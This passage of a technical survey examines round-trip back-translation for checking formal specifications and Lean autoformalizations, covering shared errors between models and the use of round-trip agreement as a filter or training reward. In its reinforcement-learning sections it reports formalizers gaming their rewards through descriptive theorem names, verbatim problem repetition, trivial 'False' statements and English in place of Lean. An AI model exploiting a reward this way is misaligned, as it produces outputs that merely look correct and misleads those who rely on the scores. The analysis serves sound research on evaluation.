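Amrollahi and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the rules, not the limit of three attempts. That seems right for exceptions and compound conditions, which are hard to express clearly in English however many attempts a model gets. Missing vocabulary is easier to fix, since someone can add the predicate and run the rule again. Until then, both formulas are approximations, and if the model uses the same substitute twice, the rule will pass even though neither formula expresses what the law requires.

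## When do both translations share the same error?

Suppose the requirement is "return the largest element of the list", where the list is never empty, and a model formalizes it like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
```

The postcondition requires only that `m` be at least as large as every element. The model left out the clause requiring `m` to be one of the elements, so for [3,7,5] the specification allows 8 or a million as well as 7.

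The usual charge against round trips is that a model that overlooked this clause once will overlook it again, so the loop repeats the error and reports agreement. In this example, that depends on how the model words the back-translation and on whether the final comparison is between two texts or two formulas:

| Back-translation | Re-formalization | Prose comparison | Formula comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
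| "returns a number at least as large as every element" | the same single clause | exposes the gap | passes |
| "returns the maximum" | both clauses | passes | exposes the gap |
| "returns the maximum" | the same single clause | passes | passes |

The wording in the top row is accurate, so a reader can notice that the number need not come from the list. The solver still passes the formulas, as it did when the sorting specification lost a clause. The model made only one mistake here, and two accurate translations preserved it.

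"Returns the maximum" is a charitable back-translation because it describes the formula's likely purpose instead of its content. Like "the list" for "a list" in the sorting example, it hides the omission from a reader, but a solver can still find it through a counterexample such as [3,7,5] with the result 8. The charge holds for both comparisons only in the bottom row, which requires a model that writes "maximum" for an upper bound and also writes an upper bound for "maximum".

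A more accurate back-translator therefore improves the prose comparison but leaves fewer differences for the formula comparison to detect. Hiding the requirement from the back-translator may make charitable wording less likely, although a method name like `Largest` still encourages it.

### Errors in each step

The same reasoning extends to the other steps and to Clover's triangle of docstring, specification and code. This table assumes that the code in the triangle is correct:

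| Where the error is | Prose comparison | Formula comparison | Clover's triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formalization only | exposed, if the judge notices what is missing | hidden | exposed, if a specification rebuilt from the docstring has the missing clause |
| Back-translation only | false alarm | false alarm, unless the re-formalization undoes the error | false alarm |
| First formalization, with a charitable back-translation | hidden | exposed, if the re-formalization follows the prose | exposed, if a specification rebuilt from the docstring has the missing clause |
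| The same, and the re-formalization repeats the omission | hidden | hidden | hidden, if rebuilding the specification from the docstring also repeats it |
| A judge that is too lenient | hidden | does not arise | weakens only the checks that compare docstrings |
| The requirement | hidden, unless the reader knows the intent | hidden | hidden |

The model used as a judge is often too lenient. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that the measured accuracy of tools that formalize competition problems was much higher when a model compared back-translations with the originals than when humans did the evaluation.

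The error in the bottom row can occur even when every translation is correct. Suppose the author wants the element farthest from zero but types "largest". For [−9,4], the intended answer is −9, but every loop will pass because the specification, the code and the sentence all give 4. A person who reads the back-translation could still catch the error, especially if an example is included.

### One error or two

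Karia and colleagues, whose loop starts from a formula, calculate how often it should pass by accident. Let *p*_I be the chance that the model describes the formula accurately and *p*_A the chance that it re-formalizes the description accurately. Let *p*_H be the chance that a wrong re-formalization of a wrong description happens to restore the original meaning. The chance of a false pass is then

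(1 − *p*_I)(1 − *p*_A)*p*_H

With *p*_I = *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_H = 0.1, this comes to one in a thousand. Karia and colleagues add that repeating the loop *n* times raises the figure to the *n*th power, so it soon becomes negligible. That step assumes errors in different rounds are independent. A model that consistently writes "not both" for a formula meaning "neither", and translates "not both" back into that formula, would cancel its own mistake in every round.

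The calculation does not cover the risk that a specification misrepresents a requirement, because this loop contains no requirement. A single error in the first formalization is enough for such a specification to pass the round-trip check if the later steps preserve the formula's meaning. If the first formalization is wrong for 20% of requirements and the later steps preserve meaning 81% of the time, about 16% of all requirements get an unfaithful specification that passes. Improving only the later steps raises this figure towards 20%.

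### How much a pass is worth

The formula for Monty's precision applies to any check that accepts some specifications and rejects others. If *p* is the share that are faithful beforehand, and *s* and *f* are the shares of faithful and unfaithful ones that pass, the chance that a passing specification is faithful is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is easier to read in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

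odds after a pass = odds before × *s*/*f*

The evidence a passed check provides depends only on the ratio *s*/*f*, so a high pass rate alone does not make a check useful. If half of the specifications are faithful and a check passes 90% of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones, a specification that passes still has a 50% chance of being faithful. A stricter check that passes 60% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others raises that chance to 75%, even though it rejects far more faithful specifications.

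In the formula comparison, suppose that the two later translations preserve a formula's meaning with the same probability *t* whether or not the formula is faithful. Then *s* and *f* both equal *t*, apart from accidental passes, and a pass is almost no evidence of faithfulness, however good the translators are. The ratio rises above 1 only if the translations are less likely to preserve the meaning of unfaithful formulas, perhaps because their oddness confuses the translator or because it corrects apparent mistakes.

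In the prose comparison, an unfaithful specification passes if the back-translation hides the fault or the judge overlooks it. If the back-translation hides 10% of faults and the judge overlooks 20% of the rest, *f* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With *s* at 0.9, the ratio *s*/*f* is about 3.2, and better translators and judges would raise it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why better models affect the two comparisons differently.

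Amrollahi and colleagues formalized Texas statutes. Their small human study, combined with the pass rates, implies a ratio of about 1.5, based on a single faulty formula that passed.

### Round trips on programming problems

Dai and colleagues ran a larger test of the formula comparison. They used 161 Python tasks from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, and 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The models that wrote SMT-LIB specifications for these included GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter both with and without its reasoning mode.

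A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference program's outputs and rejected at least one wrong output from every buggy variant of the program. There were 779 such variants for HumanEval+ and 2,587 for LiveCodeBench, including real wrong submissions. As with any finite set of tests, the percentages of correct specifications may be too high:

| Benchmark and model | No check | Round trip | Change in odds | Voting | Two languages |
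|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT | 18.3% | 23.8% | × 1.4 | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen | 34.9% | 53.6% | × 2.2 | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen with reasoning | 41.8% | 70.6% | × 3.4 | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT | 8.6% | 10.8% | × 1.3 | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen | 19.5% | 32.6% | × 2.0 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen with reasoning | 28.1% | 41.1% | × 1.8 | 57.9% | 63.9% |

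For voting, the model writes up to 30 valid specifications, a solver groups the equivalent ones, and the largest group wins. The last column is for Dai and colleagues' own method, described next.

The change in odds, calculated here from their percentages, is only a rough estimate of *s*/*f*. The column without a check covers up to 30 specifications per task, while the round trip started from ten, so the pools differ. The percentages also count every accepted specification equally, which gives more weight to tasks with more accepted specifications. A short specification for an easy task is more likely to be correct and to survive two translations. A round trip could therefore raise the percentage by accepting more specifications from easy tasks, without distinguishing correct specifications from incorrect ones within any task.

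There is some sign that easy tasks explain part of the increase. When Dai and colleagues averaged the results task by task, GPT's figure on HumanEval+ rose only from 16.7% to 18.7%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.15. Qwen's figure with reasoning rose from 30.9% to 54.1%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6, so easy tasks do not obviously explain the whole increase. These averages still leave out tasks for which the method accepted nothing.

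The round trip also accepted specifications for tasks that had no correct candidate. It accepted at least one specification for 64.6% of the HumanEval+ tasks, though only 39.2% had a correct one among the starting specifications. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 52.0% and 13.0%. So for at least three quarters of the LiveCodeBench tasks where it accepted any specification, every one it accepted was wrong. One would expect this if accurate translations preserve most errors through the round trip.

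### Formalizing twice in different languages

Voting can also fail when a model repeats the same mistake. One HumanEval+ task is to find the last position in a list where the number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Qwen wrote the correct specification in five of 30 attempts and the same wrong one, which always allows −1, in eight, so voting picks the wrong one. Drawing more samples wouldn't help if the model is more likely to produce that mistake than the correct specification.

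Dai and colleagues try to counter such preferences by having the model formalize each requirement in two artificial languages and accepting the results only if they are equivalent. Both formalizations are made from the requirement itself, without back-translation, so an omission in one cannot carry over directly to the other.

To build the languages, the system first collects ten specifications from the model, right and wrong. It then cuts each formula into fragments, and every fragment becomes a building block. The two languages cut the same formulas differently. For the largest-element example, a simplified pair could look like this:

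| | Building blocks | The correct specification |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | `InListAnd(…)`, `UpperBound` | `InListAnd(UpperBound)` |
| Language B | `Both(…, …)`, `InList`, `UpperBound` | `Both(InList, UpperBound)` |

`InListAnd(…)` means that `m` is in the list and the condition in the brackets also holds. Both versions express the same condition, but the tree for language A has two parts and the tree for language B has three. Renaming the parts can't turn one tree into the other, which is what Dai and colleagues mean by no *structure-preserving translation*. They call such pairs contrapuntal, after independent melodies that fit together in music. A solver searches for cuts that give every starting formula a different tree shape in each language.

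The hope is that a model working in two languages with different building blocks will not drop the same clause twice. Using two languages raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, in relative terms, compared with the best other method in each setting. The round trip did slightly better in one setting, HumanEval+ with Qwen's reasoning on. Averaged by task, the two languages did better than the round trip by 20.8 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 36.2.

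Most of the time, however, the method accepts nothing. It covered 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench figure amounts to about 46 acceptances in 525 combinations of task and model setting, so the LiveCodeBench percentages in the table are based on few tasks. The method also used about 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) as the round trip.

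To measure shared errors directly, Dai and colleagues counted how often two wrong specifications were equivalent. When both were in plain SMT-LIB, 25.2% of the wrong pairs were equivalent on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. When there was one in each artificial language, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. The drop on HumanEval+ seems too small to explain all of the improvement there. Much of the rest probably comes from requiring agreement at all and from giving no answer on hard tasks.

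The special pairing seems to help. When Dai and colleagues instead divided the starting specifications at random and built one language from each half, the share of correct specifications among those accepted fell by 15%. But both contrapuntal languages are built from the same starting specifications, so they can contain the same error. In 38.9% of its 216 failures, the method accepted an incorrect specification, mostly on tasks where no starting specification was correct.

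Disagreement between the languages once exposed a gap in the requirement. The task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but does not cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, and in the other all ten required "true". Thirty earlier attempts in plain SMT-LIB had produced 22 valid specifications, of which 13 required "true" and only two belonged to the "false" group that made up most of the first language's specifications. This case shows that strong agreement within one language can come from the language as much as from the requirement, though a single case does not show how often this happens.

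### Does a second model make the steps independent?

An easier way to vary the errors is to use another model, preferably from another company. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the same idea on people by having 27 programmers at two universities each independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

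*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two of the 48 accepted programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be much larger than the second.

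Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total before voting, and two other programs can easily outvote an outlier like that. But about a third of the possible groups of three still failed on at least one input, and the worst failed on 419. These failures presumably occur on inputs where several programs share the circle mistake, which voting can't correct if two of the three have made it.

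Large comparisons of models on multiple-choice questions also find shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one four-option set, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

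Assuming that models choose wrong answers at random underestimates chance agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models and instead estimates chance agreement from how often other models converged on a wrong answer to each question. It also measures how different two models' writing is by testing whether a compression program can exploit patterns common to both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so choosing dissimilar models reduced shared errors by about half without eliminating them. The correction doesn't fully account for questions that are hard for every model, so part of the remaining 0.086 may reflect difficulty.

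A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Specifications offer many more ways to be wrong than a four-option question, so two models should make the same error less often. Programs are a closer comparison. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems and calculated how much a vote among three programs would help if their failures were independent. Votes among programs by a single model achieved 27% of that gain, and votes that mixed models achieved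 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference (41% with one prompting style, 44% with several). Round trips that run the same model in fresh sessions with different instructions may therefore still repeat errors, because a fresh session removes the earlier text but doesn't change the model's tendencies.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. This may be because strong models avoid the simple programming errors that weaker ones share, whereas a multiple-choice question gives every model the same plausible wrong answer. Overlap was greater on boundary cases such as the largest permitted input, where specifications are also often wrong. Different failures sometimes had the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, most of which came from the same faulty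 idea.

A second model has a clearer advantage as a judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much filtering by a judge raised the share of correct answers. Judges from a different model family generally helped more than judges from the same family, and models gained least from judging their own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same preference on questions about medical images, even though the judges were not told which model had written each answer. The preference remained after accounting for judges that were lenient towards all models.

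### Where a second model would help

Suppose that two models each write a faithful specification for 60% of requirements, and that a specification passes if a solver proves the two equivalent. The effect of shared errors can then be worked out with invented but plausible numbers:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| If one model is wrong, the other is also wrong | 40% | 70% |
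| If both are wrong, their specifications are equivalent | 25% | 60% |
| Faithful specifications that pass (*s*) | 60% | 80% |
| Unfaithful specifications that pass (*f*) | 10% | 42% |
| *s*/*f* | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Chance that a passing specification is faithful | 90% | 74% |

When both translations share an error, more specifications pass, so the check looks better even though a pass is weaker evidence that the specification is correct. But 74% is an improvement on 60%, so the check can be useful even when the models are not independent.

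This calculation applies when both formalizations start from the requirement. In the formula comparison, the second formalization starts from the back-translation, so using a different model would not catch the error in the top row of the first table. Even a perfect, independent translator would turn "a number at least as large as every element" into the same inadequate formula. A second model would be more useful if it formalized the original requirement, "return the largest element of the list", and the solver compared its formula with the first.

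In the prose comparison, using a second model to write or judge the back-translation can help, because an error in either step can hide the original one. A different model may be less likely to describe an upper bound as "the maximum", and a different judge may be less likely to miss that the result need not be in the list. None of these experiments compared the same specification round trip with one model and with two, so they do not show how much either change would help.

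## What happens when round-trip agreement selects or trains formalizers?

Researchers also use back-translation to make training data for formalizers, to choose among several formalizations of the same request, and to supply the reward when a formalizer learns by trial and error. The systems described here formalize mathematical statements, mostly in Lean.

Errors in back-translation have more influence when round-trip agreement is used to select outputs than when back-translations are used as training data, and the most when agreement is used as a reward. A bad back-translation in the training data spoils one example. When a system keeps the highest-scoring of ten candidates, an unfaithful candidate that scores well displaces a faithful one. When the score is a reward, training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well only because the scoring is faulty.

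Choosing among several candidates gives a judge more chances to accept an unfaithful one. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected formalizations that another model had deliberately damaged. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 92.2% of them on school-level competition problems and 79.7% on undergraduate problems. If eight candidates for one problem are all unfaithful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all eight is 0.922⁸, or about 52%, on the competition problems and only 16% on the undergraduate ones. In their evaluation, Huang and colleagues therefore show the judge only the first candidate that compiles.

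### Back-translations as training pairs

A formalizer learns from pairs of English and formal statements with the same meaning. People have written few such pairs, but libraries of formal mathematics contain hundreds of thousands of theorems, and a model can translate these into English.

Translating formal statements into English is easier than the reverse. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, translate 38 Isabelle statements into English, and 29 of the results (76%) were more or less correct. Codex translated only 25% correctly in the other direction. The two figures come from different statements, but Azerbayev and colleagues later found a similar gap on 371 university-level problems, where 62.3% of translations into English were correct, compared with 13.4% of translations from English into formal statements.

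Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, explain that English can leave implicit what a formal statement has to spell out. For example, "two roots" of an equation normally means two different roots, and a formalizer has to add that they differ. They had GPT-4 translate 244,000 Isabelle statements and 88,000 Lean statements into English. After training on these pairs, the open model LLaMA-33B produced formalizations that needed at most minimal corrections for 16 to 18% of test problems, compared with none before.

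The formal half of each pair comes from an established library, so most of the errors are in the English. In one of the four examples that Jiang and colleagues print, GPT-4 translated the type `eint` as "extended integer", which usually means the integers with both plus and minus infinity, but this type adds only plus infinity. A formalizer trained on the pair may use `eint` for a request that needs both infinities. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), human annotators rated 80% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into English successful.

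GPT-4 also tended to loosen conditions or leave them out. A formalizer trained on these translations may learn to add conditions nobody requested. Charitable translations could do more harm. If the back-translator describes an upper bound as "the maximum", the formalizer learns to formalize "the maximum" as only an upper bound, so the training can itself produce errors that both translators share.

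### Filtering and ranking

*Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a round trip to decide which automatic formalizations to keep. The problems came from the Art of Problem Solving forum. One model translated each problem into Lean and, if the Lean compiled, back into English. Another model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared the two English versions and had to answer "different" if any statement in them differed.

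| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the forum | 1,088,678 |
| Well-defined, according to a model | 458,692 |
| On suitable topics | 327,870 |
| Lean version compiles | 205,079 |
| Back-translation matches | 57,231 |

Only 28% of the statements that compiled passed the comparison. Ying and colleagues checked 95 of these by hand and reported an accuracy of 93.5%, weighted by how common each topic is. Thirty of the 95 account for 88% of the weight, and one more error among the ten inequalities would have lowered the figure to about 90%. The audit did not include any of the 148,000 rejected statements, so we can't tell from it how many of those were faithful. In *Mathesis*, a round trip modelled on this one apparently rejected half of the good statements.

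Some of the remaining errors are hard to see in English. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so the exponent in `(a*b*c)^(1/3)` is 0 and the expression equals 1. A back-translator will naturally call it the cube root of *abc*. Other formalizations gave only an upper bound for a maximum, as in the `Largest` example. Even after six rounds of experts correcting samples and adding them to the training data, the model got these two patterns right only about half the time.

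Ying and colleagues then trained the model on the statements that had passed the filter:

| Training data | Compile | Pass the comparison | Share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 136,670 | 37,122 | 27% |
| Plus 341 problems checked or corrected by people | 205,079 | 57,231 | 28% |
| Plus the statements that passed the filter | 228,928 | 82,893 | 36% |

The last step increased the filter's pass count by 45%. But human reviewers found that the new model made more mistakes in number theory, especially with prime numbers, maxima and minima. Ying and colleagues give no counts, so overall accuracy may have risen or fallen.

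Such errors matter less if the statements are only used to train a prover. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), learned from millions of automatically formalized problems. A prover can still try to prove or refute a mistranslated problem, but a formalizer trained on the original problem paired with its faulty translation learns the mistranslation.

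Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, rank candidates instead of filtering them. A model writes ten Isabelle versions of a problem. Automatic provers group the equivalent ones, and each candidate's symbolic score is the share of candidates in its group. Its semantic score is the cosine similarity between the original problem and the candidate's back-translation. Li and colleagues divide each score by its total over all the candidates and combine the two:

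score = *α* log(symbolic) + (1 − *α*) log(semantic)

They settled on *α* = 0.5, which amounts to ranking the candidates by the product of the two scores.

The equivalence score and the back-translation score can each catch errors that the other misses. One problem asks for the product of 0.666… and 6, which is 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the recurring decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. The back-translations of all four would look much alike, but a prover groups only the two correct versions together. The prover would also group the trivial statement 4 = 4 with them, but the back-translation of that statement would reveal the error because it would hardly resemble the problem.

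These are the shares of problems for which the top-ranked candidate was correct, with GPT-4 as the translator:

| Ranking method | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own ranking | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Back-translation similarity | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Agreement among candidates | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Both scores | 45.3% | 43.6% |

Back-translation alone added two points on each set, less than half the gain from agreement. Li and colleagues chose *α* using the same MATH problems, which slightly favours the combination on that set, although a wide range of values worked well.

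Newer pipelines add other checks or replace the back-translation with a direct judge. *FMC* (2025) keeps Lean Workbook's filter but returns each failure to the translator for another attempt. This recovers some problems but also gives unfaithful statements more chances to pass. *CriticLean* (2025) trains a specialised critic model, and others have used its collection of formalized problems, FineLeanCorpus, as training data. The formalizer in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) can use feedback from the compiler and several model judges while it revises a statement.

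People still do much of the checking when formalizations have to be reliable. For the benchmark in *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model flags possible discrepancies, and then at least two Lean experts review every statement, flagged or not. In *Lean-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) largely automated the formalization of 430 graduate algebra problems, but found that checking the results against the textbook took the most labour.

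### The round trip as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a Stanford course project, used a round trip to compute the score.

Shebzukhov first trained a formalizer and a back-translator separately on pairs from FineLeanCorpus. The formalizer was a version of Qwen3.5 with two billion parameters. Shebzukhov then froze the back-translator, so that it stopped learning, and trained the formalizer further on 7,700 new problems with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

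1. The formalizer writes eight Lean statements for one problem.
2. The back-translator puts each of them into English.
3. The reward for each statement is the cosine similarity between its back-translation and the original problem.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.1, a reward of 0.8 becomes +2 and a reward of 0.5 becomes −1.
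5. An update makes statements with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each update and penalizes the formalizer for moving far from its starting point.

The reward does not involve the Lean compiler, which would have slowed the training down. This table gives the average similarity on problems outside the training set:

| Training | FineLeanCorpus | PutnamBench |
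|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| Supervised, in order of difficulty | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| Supervised, nine billion parameters | 0.585 | 0.548 |

The improvement from reinforcement learning is far too large to be chance, but the table measures the same quantity that the training rewarded. Shebzukhov also reports that the formalizer's cross-entropy loss on reference translations rose only from 0.680 to 0.691, so it still assigns them about the same probability. Neither measure tests whether the formalizer's own statements compile or match the problem.

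### Higher scores for the same Lean

The examples in Shebzukhov's appendix suggest where some of the improvement came from. In these four, the Lean has exactly the same meaning before and after reinforcement learning:

| Problem | Theorem's name before | Theorem's name after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fractions with a sum below 1 | `qwen` | `positive_integers_a_b_c_d` | 0.590 | 0.988 |
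| *k* = *a*² + *b*² − *c*² | `prove` | `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Compact sets of rational numbers | `prove` | `no_sequence_of_compact_sets_of_rational_numbers` | 0.205 | 0.832 |
| A sum of binomial coefficients | `Nat.choose_sum` | `sum_of_binomial_coefficients` | 0.311 | 0.923 |

Changing a theorem's name doesn't change what the theorem states, but in all four cases the back-translator copied the Lean code before the change and wrote English after it. Shebzukhov noticed this pattern too, but picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how common it is. In at least one other example the Lean itself improved, because the new version limits a condition to *n* ≥ 2, as the problem does.

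The fractions example is wrong both before and after. In the problem, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive integers with *a*/*b* + *c*/*d* < 1, and the task is to prove that 1 − *a*/*b* − *c*/*d* is greater than 1/1983³. Both Lean versions use whole-number division, which rounds down. The condition then makes both fractions 0, and 1/1983³ is also 0, so the statement reduces to 1 > 0. Yet the back-translation reproduces the problem almost word for word.

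Another problem asks for a proof that the area of a right triangle with whole-number sides, ½*ab*, is never a perfect square. In the Lean version, 1/2 rounds down to 0, so every triangle has an area of 0. Since 0 is a perfect square, the Lean theorem is false, but it still scored 0.952. FineLeanCorpus's version has the same mistake, so both models may have learned it from their training data. A correct statement about a limit scored only 0.220, because the back-translator copied the Lean code.

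The perfect score in the table came from a back-translation that repeated the original problem verbatim. The Lean again differs slightly from the problem, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. For *k* = 0, it accepts 1, 2 and 3, since 1 + 4 − 9 counts as 0. Shebzukhov calls this kind of repetition reward hacking, because the formalizer gets the full reward regardless of the quality of the Lean. The back-translator did not see the original problem, but a descriptive theorem name can reveal some of its wording.

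The nine-billion-parameter model often wrote English reasoning instead of Lean. On the fractions problem, that English scored 0.738, higher than the smaller model's Lean after supervised training. The larger model's averages in the earlier table are therefore a poor guide to how well it formalizes.

Shebzukhov acknowledges that using one back-translator for both the reward and the evaluation may inflate the scores, but expects the back-translator's errors to affect all models equally. That seems optimistic, because only one model was trained against this back-translator, so its lead may be inflated too. A better test would give every theorem a neutral name, as Clover did with `foo`, and use a back-translator that was not used in training.

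### Adding the compiler and a judge

Huang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the Lean compiles *and* a model judges it consistent with the problem, and 0 otherwise. They also tried each condition alone:

| Reward | What the formalizer learned to write | Compiles | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | the same trivial statement for every problem | 100% | 0% |
| Judge only | the original problem in English | 0.27% | 74.66% |

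In the published example of the first failure, the theorem just states `False`. The equivalent for program specifications would be `ensures true`. The second failure resembles the English reasoning in Shebzukhov's experiment. A compiler would have rejected the output in both of these last two cases.

Training with both conditions on 859 problems without reference translations raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate on a new set of undergraduate problems from 2.4% to 9.6%. Supervised training on 25,200 pairs raised it to 7.5%. Huang and colleagues remove comments from the Lean code before giving it to the judge, so a formalizer can't pass by pasting the problem into a comment.

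Several other systems use a similar reward. In *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues combined a model judge with Lean's check, and *MathForm* (2026) does the same with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) adds a continuous score from the judge, which can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. With yes-or-no rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, so *MathForm* discards such groups.

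*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards self-criticism. Its model writes a Lean statement, criticizes it and revises it within one output. One judge rewards the final statement, and another rewards each accurate criticism. The second reward is meant to stop the model from approving its own work by default. On PutnamBench, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 57.3%. Without reinforcement learning it scored 49.4%, and a model trained on the same data to answer in one pass scored 40.8%. Self-criticism therefore contributed about as much as the rewards.

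### Do the gains survive an independent check?

A formalizer may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in training and Qwen2.5-7B in the evaluation. They also reviewed 100 outputs by hand from their own formalizer and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing one that had learned from pairs. These are the shares of compiled statements that each kind of reviewer accepted:

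| Formalizer | Human review | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% |
| FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% |

The judge scored both about 12 points too high, so FormaRL's lead is about the same in either column. This is good evidence that the reward produced a real improvement, though the size of the lead is uncertain because the samples are so small.

The judges in *ReForm* were less independent, because the two models that evaluated the results had also supplied the training rewards. A critic model from the *CriticLean* project had rewarded the final statements, and Qwen3-235B had rewarded the criticisms. The smaller version of ReForm beat the best other formalizer of its size by an average of 14.8 points when Qwen3 judged and 18.0 when the critic did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the critic is more sensitive to fine distinctions in hard problems. But a model trained to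 satisfy this critic would be expected to do especially well with it.

Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of ReForm's statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Qwen3's figures were close, at 87.7% and 65.6%. The reviewers did not examine the other formalizer's statements, so the size of the lead still depends on the two judges.

Chen and colleagues also tested the judges on 859 expert-labelled statements, and Qwen3 was right on 82.9% and the critic on 79.1%. They argue that ReForm's gains are too large for such errors to explain. Their calculation works if the errors are random, but training can exploit a judge's consistent mistakes, which don't average out.

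Comparison with a trusted reference formalization is harder to exploit. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) reports BEq, a proof-based measure of equivalence to a reference. Over 450 training steps, the reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347, while the average BEq score on the benchmarks rose from 0.258 to 0.303. But references can be wrong. Experts in Chen and colleagues' study found errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's human-written statements.

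Logical equivalence can also be too coarse a test. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, even if one is as trivial as 4 = 4, so a strong enough prover could match a formalization with an unrelated reference. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore also require the parts of the two statements to play the same roles. Their tool certifies that two statements are equivalent or that they are not, and reports "Inconclusive" if it can certify neither.

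A rule-based back-translator, such as Ranta's Informath, could stop formalizers from exploiting names, because it derives a statement's English from the formula. It would still hide the rounding errors if its symbol table used the same phrase for both kinds of division. Somebody would have to give whole-number division its own wording, such as "*a* divided by *b*, rounded down".

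## Can back-translation catch wrongly formalized theorems?

A theorem with a rounding error in its statement can still have a valid proof. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every step, compares the proof only with the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel a trust boundary because Lean guarantees nothing about the translation of the original problem into Lean. When the kernel accepts an AI system's proof, a person still has to read the statement but can skip the proof.

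### Proofs of the wrong problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Many of them have Lean versions in an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes this library, which holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open problems.

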